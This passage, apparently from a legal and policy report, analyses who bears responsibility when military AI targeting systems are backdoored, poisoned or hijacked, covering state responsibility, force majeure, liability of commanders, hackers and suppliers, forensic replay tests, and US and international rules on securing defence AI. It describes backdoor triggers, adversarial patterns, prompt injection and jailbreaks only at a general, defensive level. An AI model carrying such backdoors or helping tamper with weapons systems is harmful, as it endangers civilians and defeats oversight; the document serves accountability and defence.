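The last case is the hardest to fit into Article 36, which mentions the study, development, acquisition and adoption of weapons but not their later use. However, if reviewers approved the system because they believed only authorised staff could change the model, and that turns out to be false, their approval no longer has a sound basis. Even if Article 36 does not require a new review, Article 57 requires commanders to take the flaw into account before the next strike.

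Requiring a full review of every repair could make civilians less safe, since units might leave flaws unrepaired to avoid the review. A deployer can decide in advance which repairs need only a quick comparison test. It can also suspend the system when a serious flaw appears and no tested repair is ready.

### Whether the state is responsible

Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats what a person or group did as the state's own conduct. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but many of them reflect customary law. Soldiers' conduct is usually easy to attribute because Article 4 covers all state organs, including the armed forces.

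Boutin sees a possible difficulty, because attribution requires human conduct, and an operator who approves a machine's suggestions without time to assess them may have little influence over the result. In such cases she bases attribution on the decisions to adopt and deploy the system, and concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, likewise argues that an unintended strike by an autonomous weapon is still an act of the person who used it, and of that person's state. Gaeta discusses system failures, but the same reasoning applies to a corrupted targeting system that the deployer's own people chose to use. It applies less easily to a hijacked missile, because a hacker has taken the user's place.

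The strike on the convoy is therefore the deployer's act in all four versions, but that does not settle whether it broke the law. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility. In her example, villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards a military base at night. The base's AI defence system flags them as a threat, human sentries agree, and the commander orders the base to fire. If no other precaution was feasible, she thinks it is defensible to call this an honest and reasonable mistake that did not violate the principle of distinction. It makes no legal difference whether the false information came from software or from the sentries.

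Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can break the ban on attacking civilians. Some say it can, because they regard the ban as an objective rule: AP I mentions intent only when it lists the most serious violations. Pacholska finds modest support for the opposite view. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found that the evidence did not suggest Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. The High Court in London said in 2017 that the principle of distinction prohibits "intentional attacks against civilians", and Israel, New Zealand and the United States also include intent in the rule. She rejects the argument that states' voluntary payments to victims prove this view, since states make the same payments after obvious violations.

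If reasonable mistakes are lawful, the deployer whose system had an undetectable backdoor owes the victims' families no compensation. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, are less confident than Pacholska that the existing rules are adequate. They say it can be hard to establish whether unintended harm is a violation and, because so many people are involved, who committed it and when.

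Pacholska accepts that the gap exists but says it comes from IHL itself, not from AI. She is right about the legal rule, but manipulation makes the gap more serious in practice. Reasonable mistakes normally happen by chance, but an adversary can design one that even a careful deployer will make, and can repeat it wherever the deployer uses the same model.

One solution would be strict liability, under which a state pays for certain harm even if it was not at fault. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed this for autonomous weapons in 2016, and Boutin thinks states should debate it, although it would require new rules. Strict liability would suit the version with the undetectable backdoor, because the deployer chose to use the system and is better able than the families to seek compensation from the adversary.

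The deployer that left a flaw unrepaired has a much weaker case, because it is not reasonable to trust a system after ignoring a warning about it. The case of the concealed breach is closer to that of the undetectable backdoor. A private supplier's silence is not normally attributable to the state, so the deployer answers only for its own checks. Investigators would ask whether it inspected the supplier's security and compared the delivered model with the version reviewers had tested. That comparison would not reveal the tampering if the intruders altered the model before the review. A force that adds suppliers faster than it adds staff to evaluate them, as Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has done, may find it harder to show that its checks were reasonable.

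The neutral country can bring a claim for its four aid workers. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* explains that any other state may also invoke the deployer's responsibility, because states owe compliance with the basic rules of IHL to the whole international community. If the adversary claimed compensation for the deaths of its own citizens, Article 39 of the 2001 Articles would allow the amount to be reduced because the adversary's tampering had contributed to those deaths.

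### Whether force majeure excuses the deployer

Force majeure excuses a state that would otherwise be responsible. Under Article 23, an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, must make it materially impossible to obey the rule. A state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct caused the situation, even in part, or if it assumed the risk.

Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, applies these elements to autonomous weapons. In one of her examples, French officers at target practice in 1906 accidentally killed an American on a passing ship, and France had to pay because the officers had been careless. In another, a later dispute over a lighthouse that Greece had requisitioned in 1915, a tribunal accepted force majeure because enemy action had destroyed the lighthouse, which shows that the excuse can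 succeed in wartime.

Albader concludes that a state should never be able to excuse harm by an autonomous weapon as unforeseeable, even if someone hacked the weapon. Officials have warned about such hacking for years, she argues, so a state that deploys the weapon anyway assumes the risk. She compares this with the treaty on space objects, which makes the launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, took a slightly milder view in March 2026. He argued that a state cannot excuse a failure to guard against well-known methods such as data poisoning, but that a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal link between the state's conduct and the harm.

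Albader's argument about risk goes too far. As she notes, a state can assume a risk expressly, by agreement or by clear implication. But using a lawful weapon does not clearly imply a promise to pay for everything an enemy does to it. The space treaty gives her little support, because its drafters had to write absolute liability into the text. A state can also know that hackers exist without being able to foresee a particular hack.

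Force majeure covers only conduct that a state cannot avoid, so it does not excuse the convoy strike, because the deceived commander could have held fire. It is more likely to apply to a hijacked missile, since the deployer may be unable to regain control of the missile or destroy it.

Force majeure would rarely change the outcome. If reasonable mistakes are lawful, a deployer who took care does not need the excuse, and carelessness rules it out. It matters mainly if the ban on attacking civilians applies regardless of fault. Even then, Albader argues, force majeure cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart, and she considers the principle of distinction one of these norms.

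Pacholska and Albader also disagree about weapon malfunctions. Pacholska says lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, whereas a design failure that the state overlooked may breach Article 36. Albader holds the state responsible for all its weapons' malfunctions. A backdoor doesn't fit either of Pacholska's categories well, because the model is doing what it was trained to do, but the deployer never intended it to learn that behavior.

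### Hackers with unclear ties to a state

To hold the adversary state responsible for the private hackers, investigators must identify the group and prove its connection to the state. Article 8 of the 2001 Articles attributes a group's conduct to a state that instructed, directed or controlled it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice required "effective control" over the specific operation. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control", which means that the state helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. Zigane thinks overall control suits AI better because it is so difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

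But the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The Yugoslavia tribunal itself used the test only for organised, hierarchical groups. For individuals and loosely organised groups, it looked for specific instructions or public approval afterwards. Many hacking groups have changing members and no clear command structure, so even the looser test may not cover them.

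| What investigators can prove | The adversary state's responsibility |
|---|---|
| State officers ordered this hack | Responsible for the hack under both tests |
| The state funds and helps to plan the work of a well-organised group, but did not direct this hack | Responsible under overall control, but probably not under effective control |
| The state only supplied the hacking tool | Probably not responsible for the hack, but possibly for failing to ensure respect for IHL |
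| The state knew about the hack and let the group work from its territory | Not responsible for the hack itself, but possibly for failing to stop it |
| The state praised the hack afterwards | Responsible only if it adopted the hack as its own |

The deployer's own responsibility does not depend on whether the hackers were soldiers or volunteers. Its mistake was reasonable if its defences against hacking and its checks on the target were reasonable.

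### Commanders, programmers and hackers

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an unlawful act. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) covers people who intentionally direct attacks against civilians, or who launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who sincerely believed the buses were rocket launchers did neither.

The unrepaired flaw is a harder case if the commander knew about it, because approving the strike without further checks might then be reckless. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that recklessness was enough for guilt when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The ICC's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have generally interpreted this as excluding recklessness. Bo and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to revive the dispute. They also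 note that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, so a state can be responsible for a commander's carelessness even if the commander committed no crime.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A computer model is not a subordinate in this sense, so the doctrine does not make a commander liable when a compromised system kills civilians and no human subordinate committed a crime.

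Military discipline covers more conduct than criminal law does. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. A fault had cut off the aircraft's video and messaging links, and the crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The US investigation found violations of the law of war but no war crime, because the crew had not intended to hit a hospital. The military disciplined or reprimanded 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges. A commander who ignored the report about the update server could expect similar treatment.

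Pacholska worries that commanders could also receive too much blame. A fully autonomous weapon might pass its legal review, be used in the conditions it was tested for, and still fail. She thinks it would be unfair to try the commander in a military court to establish the state's responsibility, and suggests treating such weapons as agents of the state. Boutin considers a similar idea but is wary of it because it would support the view that machines can have legal personality. The convoy case does not require treating the weapon as an agent, since a person approved the strike.

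Programmers are usually even harder to hold liable for a war crime because, as Gaeta points out, they tend to work in peacetime, without the necessary link to a particular armed conflict. She suggests that Article 36 might impose a duty on the individuals who develop or acquire a weapon, so that a serious breach could lead to criminal liability, but she leaves the idea for further study. Such liability would matter most for an official who approved a targeting system without testing it.

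Private hackers may have more to fear from ordinary criminal law. Unlike soldiers, civilians have no immunity for lawful acts of war. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down the airliner MH17 over Ukraine. The men had no combatant immunity, so they were guilty even if they had thought it was a military aircraft. If prosecutors could show that hackers had the necessary intent and that their tampering caused the deaths, a court with jurisdiction could try them for murder or manslaughter without proof that they worked for a state.

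### Suppliers

A supplier that concealed a breach has probably broken its contract. The deployer could seek compensation or cancel the agreement, and US contract security rules might add penalties. But the compensation would go to the deployer, not to the families of the dead. The supplier may not bear the final cost, because a 1958 US law lets the government agree to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous risks.

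The families would have to sue for negligence or for a defective product. American military suppliers have a special defence, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and its co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The court ruled that federal law protects a supplier from a claim about a design defect on three conditions:

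- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A supplier that knew intruders had accessed its model and said nothing would fail the last condition. It would probably fail the second as well, since the government had approved a different model. But the defence might succeed if the supplier had warned that the design was insecure and the deployer had insisted on it anyway.

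In April 2026 the Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor* gave injured people another possible way to sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*, Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was injured in 2016 when an employee of the contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing on a US base in Afghanistan. He sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. Lower courts had dismissed the claim because Fluor was working as part of combat operations under military command.

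The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*. It held that federal law did not block the claim, because Hencely was suing over conduct that the military had not authorised and that had allegedly broken its instructions. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* explains that the *Boyle* defence applies only if the government told the contractor to do what led to the claim. A military customer is very unlikely to have told its supplier to conceal a breach, so the defence would probably not protect a supplier that concealed one.

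The ruling allows such a case to continue but does not establish negligence. Hencely was an American suing over an attack on an American base, while the convoy's families would have to persuade a US court to hear a claim about deaths in a foreign war. The government could also try to keep key evidence out of court as a state secret. Suing the US government instead would be even harder, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country.

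A 2024 EU directive makes product liability rules stricter by treating software as a product and allowing courts to consider weak cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a hacker's involvement does not by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. However, it is doubtful whether the directive would cover people killed by a weapon in a war outside the EU.

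### Proving that tampering caused the strike

Finding an altered model is not enough to show that the alteration caused the deaths, because the original might have made the same mistake. Investigators need the image the system received and an exact copy of the model that processed it. They can then run the image through that copy and the clean version that reviewers approved, and repeat the test after digitally replacing the tarpaulins with plain ones.

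| Result of the test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the fielded model says "launcher" | Someone changed the model after its approval, although an authorised update could have caused the error |
| Both models say "launcher", but not with plain tarpaulins | The colours caused the error, through a backdoor or an adversarial input |
| Both models say "launcher" with either kind of tarpaulin | An ordinary error, or poisoning that does not need a trigger |
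| Neither model says "launcher", but the log does | Someone changed the label or the log, or the saved image is not the one that the system received |

Bo and colleagues expect digital logs to help investigators trace decisions to particular people, but expect the difficulty of explaining an AI system's output to hinder them. The replay test partly avoids this difficulty because investigators only need to know whether changing the model or the tarpaulins changes the label, not why the network chose it. To distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial input, they could try the image on models trained on unrelated data, since adversarial inputs often transfer between models and backdoors usually do not. The result would still be circumstantial, and the training data would be better evidence.

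The logs also have to show what appeared on the commander's screen, who approved the strike, and every change to the model. An intruder may try to erase these entries. One defence is to give each log entry $m_i$ a short code $h_i$ that also depends on the code before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,m_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, a calculation whose result changes unpredictably if anyone alters its input. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later code. If the deployer regularly sends the latest code to an outside body, neither an intruder nor the deployer can secretly rewrite the earlier entries. But the codes cannot be used to detect an entry that was false when the system recorded it.

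Most of the evidence belongs to organisations that the families might want to blame. The deployer holds the drone video, the fielded model and the approval records. The supplier holds the training data and the access logs for its own computers, and those logs are the best evidence of the concealed breach. Hencely relied largely on the Army's investigation of the bombing, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). The families of people killed in the Minab school strike cannot do the same, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

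International courts can make some allowance when one state controls the evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area where the mines had been. The neutral country could argue for the same approach because only the deployer controls its logs. But in the same case, Britain refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it.

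A deployer that pleads force majeure has to prove it, and one that claims a reasonable mistake will need evidence of the checks it made. The deployer may be reluctant to release its logs, since the adversary could learn from them which methods worked. Some systems, like the early NGC2 prototype, may not have the necessary records, so the deployer might be unable to prove that an intruder changed a target or to rule out that its own staff did.

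## The United States law on securing defence AI

International humanitarian law does not clearly oblige a deployer to keep intruders out of its AI. The United States has begun to create such a duty in its own law through the annual defence authorisation act, in which Congress sets military policy and approves spending. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for the AI it uses, and Section 1513 requires it to set security rules for its AI suppliers.

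### A policy for the Pentagon's own AI

Section 1512 gave the defence secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy. The policy must address seven threats, which are listed in the full text on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025).

| Threat | What it means |
|---|---|
| Model serialization attacks | Hiding malicious code in the file that stores a trained model, so that it runs when somebody opens the file |
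| Model tampering | Changing a model without permission, for example by replacing its weights |
| Data leakage | Letting secret information escape through a model or the software around it |
| Adversarial prompt injection | Hiding instructions in material that a language model reads |
| Model extraction | Copying a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers |
| Model jailbreaks | Wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules |
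| Supply chain attacks | Corrupting data, software or models before they reach the Pentagon |

The list omits printed patterns that fool a camera. The Pentagon could still include them in the policy, because the list is not exhaustive and the policy must also set testing standards for resilience against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". But the named threats mostly involve files, networks and text, so an office that works only from the list could overlook a printed panel on a roof, the kind of threat that DARPA's SABER programme is testing.

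The policy must also cover the whole life of a system, draw on security frameworks that industry already uses, and set out training for staff.

By 31 August 2026 the secretary also had to report to the armed services committees of both houses on how well the Pentagon's existing practices work. The report had to identify gaps, assess commercial tools for defending AI while it is running, and include any requests for extra money or legal powers. Congress also asked about the risks of unauthorised AI software, including models from hostile countries. These risks matter because an analyst who pastes a document into an unapproved chatbot bypasses every protection on the approved one.

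### Security rules for suppliers

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards. The framework must deal with disloyal staff, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. It must also include continuous monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents.

The rules apply to any "covered entity", meaning an organisation whose contract or other agreement with the Pentagon involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting covered AI. A cloud company that only stores a model therefore counts. A firm that labels images for a contractor probably does not, because its agreement is with the contractor. The Pentagon could close that gap by requiring contractors to pass the rules on to their suppliers. Contract terms would not bind people who post pictures on public websites, so the contractor would have to check those pictures for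 data poisoning.

Covered technology includes the finished product, the source code, the model weights, the training data, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software that developers use to evaluate whether a system is trustworthy. An intruder who can alter that software can make a poisoned model pass the evaluation.

The framework must be risk-based, with the level of security set by how much harm theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. The Pentagon must prioritise the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest hackers most. The strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of a national security system, a legal category for information systems that the government or its contractors use on its behalf for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating a weapon. A company's own training computers would often fall outside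 this category, so the strictest tier could bring near-military security to commercial data centres.

However, capability is an imperfect guide to danger. A drone's small vision model is far less capable than a large language model, and few thieves would try hard to copy it, but tampering with it could kill people within seconds. The law's wording allows the Pentagon to put such a model in a high tier, because security must reflect the risk of tampering as well as theft. But the instruction to prioritise the most capable systems favours a lower tier.

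Congress also required the secretary to weigh the security benefits of each new requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. The rules must be narrowly tailored to what each supplier does. These limits should prevent pointless paperwork, but they also give suppliers an argument against almost any rule, because the harm from a delay is easier to see than the benefit of preventing an intrusion.

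### Procurement rules and the CMMC scheme

To bind suppliers to the framework, the Pentagon must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its additions to the government's purchasing rules, or take similar action. DFARS clauses become part of a company's contract. The framework must also build, as far as feasible, on existing schemes, including Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the Pentagon's AI rules could become a standard for the wider market because it buys so much.

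CMMC Phase 1, which began in November 2025, relies on companies assessing themselves. Phase 2 would have required outside assessors to certify contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, starting on 10 November 2026. On 13 July, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended Phase 2 and began a 60-day review. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) quotes Davies's memo, which called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly. Davies wrote that high costs and a severe shortage of assessors were driving small and new companies away from Pentagon work.

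The Department of War's procurement memo *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) put the suspension into effect. Officials may still ask for self-assessments, but they must remove the suspended requirements from current tenders and, at the next convenient point, from existing contracts. Contractors must still meet 110 security controls and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The government will do some assessments itself, and it can sue companies that lie about their compliance.

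The suspension does not repeal Section 1513, and the Pentagon can still write AI security clauses into contracts, but it removes the most obvious way to check that suppliers obey them. The 60 days ran out in mid-September, and unless the Pentagon revives outside certification, suppliers would mostly assess their own compliance with any AI rules added to CMMC. That would include a supplier that has concealed a break-in, like the one in the convoy example, and the threat of a lawsuit would deter it from lying only if someone was likely to find out.

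Even a fully working CMMC would not have been enough to secure defence AI, because its controls are mainly meant to keep information secret. A contractor could protect every file and still train a model on a poisoned public dataset. An AI version would need extra controls, such as records of where training data came from and digital signatures on models. It would also need assessors who understand machine learning, and the Pentagon says there are too few ordinary assessors.

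### Results so far

| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Department-wide AI security policy (Section 1512) | 16 June 2026 |
| Update to Congress on the supplier framework (Section 1513) | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on existing practices (Section 1512) | 31 August 2026 |
| Framework for assessing AI models (Section 1533) | June 2027 |
| The supplier framework itself (Section 1513) | None |

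The Pentagon does not appear to have published the policy, the report or the supplier framework. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted that the June deadline for the update had passed and argued that the framework's content matters more than the update. The lack of publication does not prove that the Pentagon missed its deadlines, because the act requires it to send the update and the report to Congress, not to publish them. But a department-wide policy would be hard to keep out of public view for six months, although it could be on an internal network.

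Davies signed some AI guidance on 31 August, the day the report was due. But the guidance covers the use of AI to develop software, a much narrower subject than that of Section 1512 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

The supplier framework could take years to come into force, judging by the history of CMMC. Crowell & Moring trace CMMC to the defence act for fiscal 2020, and it took effect in the autumn of 2025. If AI rules took as long, they would start to bind suppliers in about 2031.

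Other parts of the 2026 act may produce results sooner. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), Section 1533 called for a team to assess AI models by June 2026, and for a framework with testing procedures and security requirements a year later. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two more provisions. One directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The other prevents the defence secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams without first giving Congress a formal certification. Keeping these teams may be the most practical protection, because someone has to test the systems to find their flaws.

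### Interference with autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has set separate rules for autonomous weapons since 2012. The January 2023 version requires realistic tests to show that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. It treats jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber operations and supply-chain infiltration as possible causes of failure. The directive therefore covers printed patterns much more clearly than Section 1512 does.

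Designers must include cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to what could happen if the weapon hit the wrong target or an outsider interfered with it. If a weapon cannot finish its task within the time and area that its commander set, it must stop or request new instructions. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not pick new targets when it loses contact with its operator, so an adversary should not be able to make it do so by jamming the link.

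Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The directive is internal policy, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. The directive covers weapons, whereas Maven is software that suggests targets to people. A poisoned model in Maven could therefore lead to the same strike as one in a drone without going through the directive's tests.

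### Foreign AI and supply-chain risk

Section 1532 of the 2026 act bans the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer, or suppliers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The secretary can make exceptions for research and evaluation, and for work such as counterterrorism. The ban is fairly easy to apply to a finished foreign product, but harder to apply to an American product built on a downloaded Chinese model, unless the supplier discloses which model it started from. The ban also doesn't protect against American models trained on poisoned public data.

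The Pentagon has a separate power to exclude individual suppliers from its most sensitive systems. The procurement memo defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. A planted backdoor fits that definition. Before using the power, the Pentagon must obtain a recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment. It must then determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

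In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the ultimatum that preceded the label. In court, government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter its model during a war if it objected to an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once the model was running on military networks.

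In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that Anthropic lost its challenge in September and that the label more often goes to companies suspected of links to hostile governments.

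The government's concern is reasonable in principle, because a supplier that can change a model remotely has the access an intruder would want. But any supplier with such access poses this risk, whatever its views on the use of its products. A deployer can reduce the risk by holding its own copy of the weights and testing each update before installing it.

Another 2026 case concerned the technology company Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company under a different law. The listing normally bars Pentagon contracts with firms that share Alibaba's lobbyists. After a court order on 5 July, the Pentagon temporarily lifted that bar, but its contracting officers must still treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes.

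### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The next defence act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, and the House released its version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides still had differences to settle. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on making weapons more resistant to hacking and a trial of software that automatically checks how well the data in AI systems is protected.

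The most relevant House proposal is a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but it is not confirmed that the December text keeps it. The programme was in the bill that the House Armed Services Committee approved in June by 44 votes to 12, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The draft is in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

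Under the draft, an incident includes any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, goes outside its approved limits or becomes much less reliable in realistic use. Near misses count too. Nobody has to know the cause of an incident before reporting it, which is sensible because manipulation and ordinary error can look the same at first. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, even if nobody has.

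A designated official would sort reports by whether they need a response locally, from one programme or across the department. For reports in the last group, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any fix was in place before it continued using the system. That rule could have prevented the strike in the version of the convoy case with an unrepaired flaw, but only if the official had decided that the flaw needed a department-wide response. For a flaw in a single programme, the draft leaves the response to the official's judgement.

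The draft protects people who report problems in good faith, but only from punishment "on the basis of that report alone". *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, warns that this may be less protection than contractors hope for, and that the broad definitions could make companies reluctant to show the Pentagon unfinished models. That would be a drawback, since flaws are usually cheapest to fix before a model is finished. The draft would partly make up for it by having the designated official issue alerts and guidance about recurring failures where appropriate, which would show other programmes what to look for. The Pentagon would also send Congress an annual report on trends.

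A second House proposal would give the Pentagon a year to update its rules on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. The new rules would also have to extend to AI that helps develop targets or recommends strikes, which would bring in systems like Maven. They would have to cover record-keeping, operator overrides, and how to reapprove a system quickly after its model or data changes.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a separate bill aimed at suppliers with AI contracts worth at least $100 million. These suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights and how they protect them (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would also have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities within seven days of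 recognising them as material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

Contractors must already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that duty concerns sensitive government information. An intruder could alter a commercial model on a company's own computers without accessing any such information. The bill would cover such an intrusion, but its threshold would exclude many smaller companies, including some that make software for drones.

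### The case for speed

Three weeks after the 2026 act became law, the defence secretary issued an AI strategy that instead emphasised speed. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls for the newest AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It lists testing, certification and security approvals among the possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

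The board cannot waive Sections 1512 and 1513, but those sections leave nearly all the detail to the Pentagon. Much of what protects a system day to day is in internal policies, such as Directive 3000.09, and test procedures. A determined official could therefore formally comply with the act while waiving many of the checks that would give it any effect.

There are also security arguments for approving AI models quickly. Newer language models have generally become harder to manipulate with hidden instructions, so a military that takes a year to approve a model may end up with one that is easier to manipulate than newer models and that adversaries have had a year to study. Slow approval also delays fixes. Rules that are expensive to follow can leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers, making it more dependent on each of them.

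The opposing argument is that a deployer learns little about a new model in 30 days. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress to put stronger safeguards in the 2027 act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports Section 1513 in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

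The workload alone is a problem. If four suppliers each release a new model every two months, the Pentagon has to assess 24 models a year. At three weeks per assessment, that is 72 weeks of work, so the Pentagon would have to hire a second team or shorten the tests.

Adopting new models quickly helps most against weaknesses that developers have fixed in the latest version. It helps much less against a backdoor, which may pass from one version to the next if both learned from the same poisoned data. The Pentagon could reduce the conflict between speed and security by introducing each new model in stages. Staff could use it for routine paperwork within 30 days, but not for work with enemy documents or target lists until testers have spent longer trying to break it.

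A third House proposal tries to combine the two aims. It would adopt the 30-day goal for the Pentagon's shared AI platforms while requiring adversarial testing, supply-chain checks and compliance with the policies under Sections 1512 and 1513. But the only measurements it specifically requires are the times the Pentagon takes to evaluate, approve, deploy and update a model. Officials would have a reason to cut tests short, because they would have to report these times every year but not how many flaws the tests found.

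## What states have agreed internationally on the security of military AI

The American rules bind only the US government and its suppliers. No treaty specifically requires states to protect military AI from manipulation, and it is unclear how far existing IHL requires this. Governments have instead agreed a series of political texts that create expectations but no legal obligations, and the oldest has the clearest wording on hacking.

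### The 2019 principles

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has met under the convention since 2017 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. In 2019, the member states endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles.

Under one principle, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)". They should also consider the risks that the weapons will proliferate and that terrorists will acquire them. Another principle makes risk assessment part of design, testing and deployment.

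A state could comply with this principle by considering the risk of hacking and deciding to do nothing. The principle applies when states develop or buy a weapon, so it does not clearly cover a flaw found after delivery, like the one in the convoy example. The term "data spoofing" describes false satellite signals better than it describes printed patterns.

But the principle has unusually wide support. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not block this one.

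### How the wording faded

From 2024 to 2026 the experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention hacking, spoofing or tampering, but several of its clauses would give some protection against manipulation.

| Clause in the draft | How it could help | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | It rules out a weapon that the deployer knows an enemy can redirect | Flaws the deployer does not know about |
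| The system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without a human | It stops a model from drifting away from its orders | An intruder who changes the parameters, since the intruder is human |
| States should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in self-destruction | It could end a hijacking | An intruder may block the command or use it against the deployer |
| States should test weapons, including in realistic simulations | Tests could include deception | Nothing says that the tests need an adversary |
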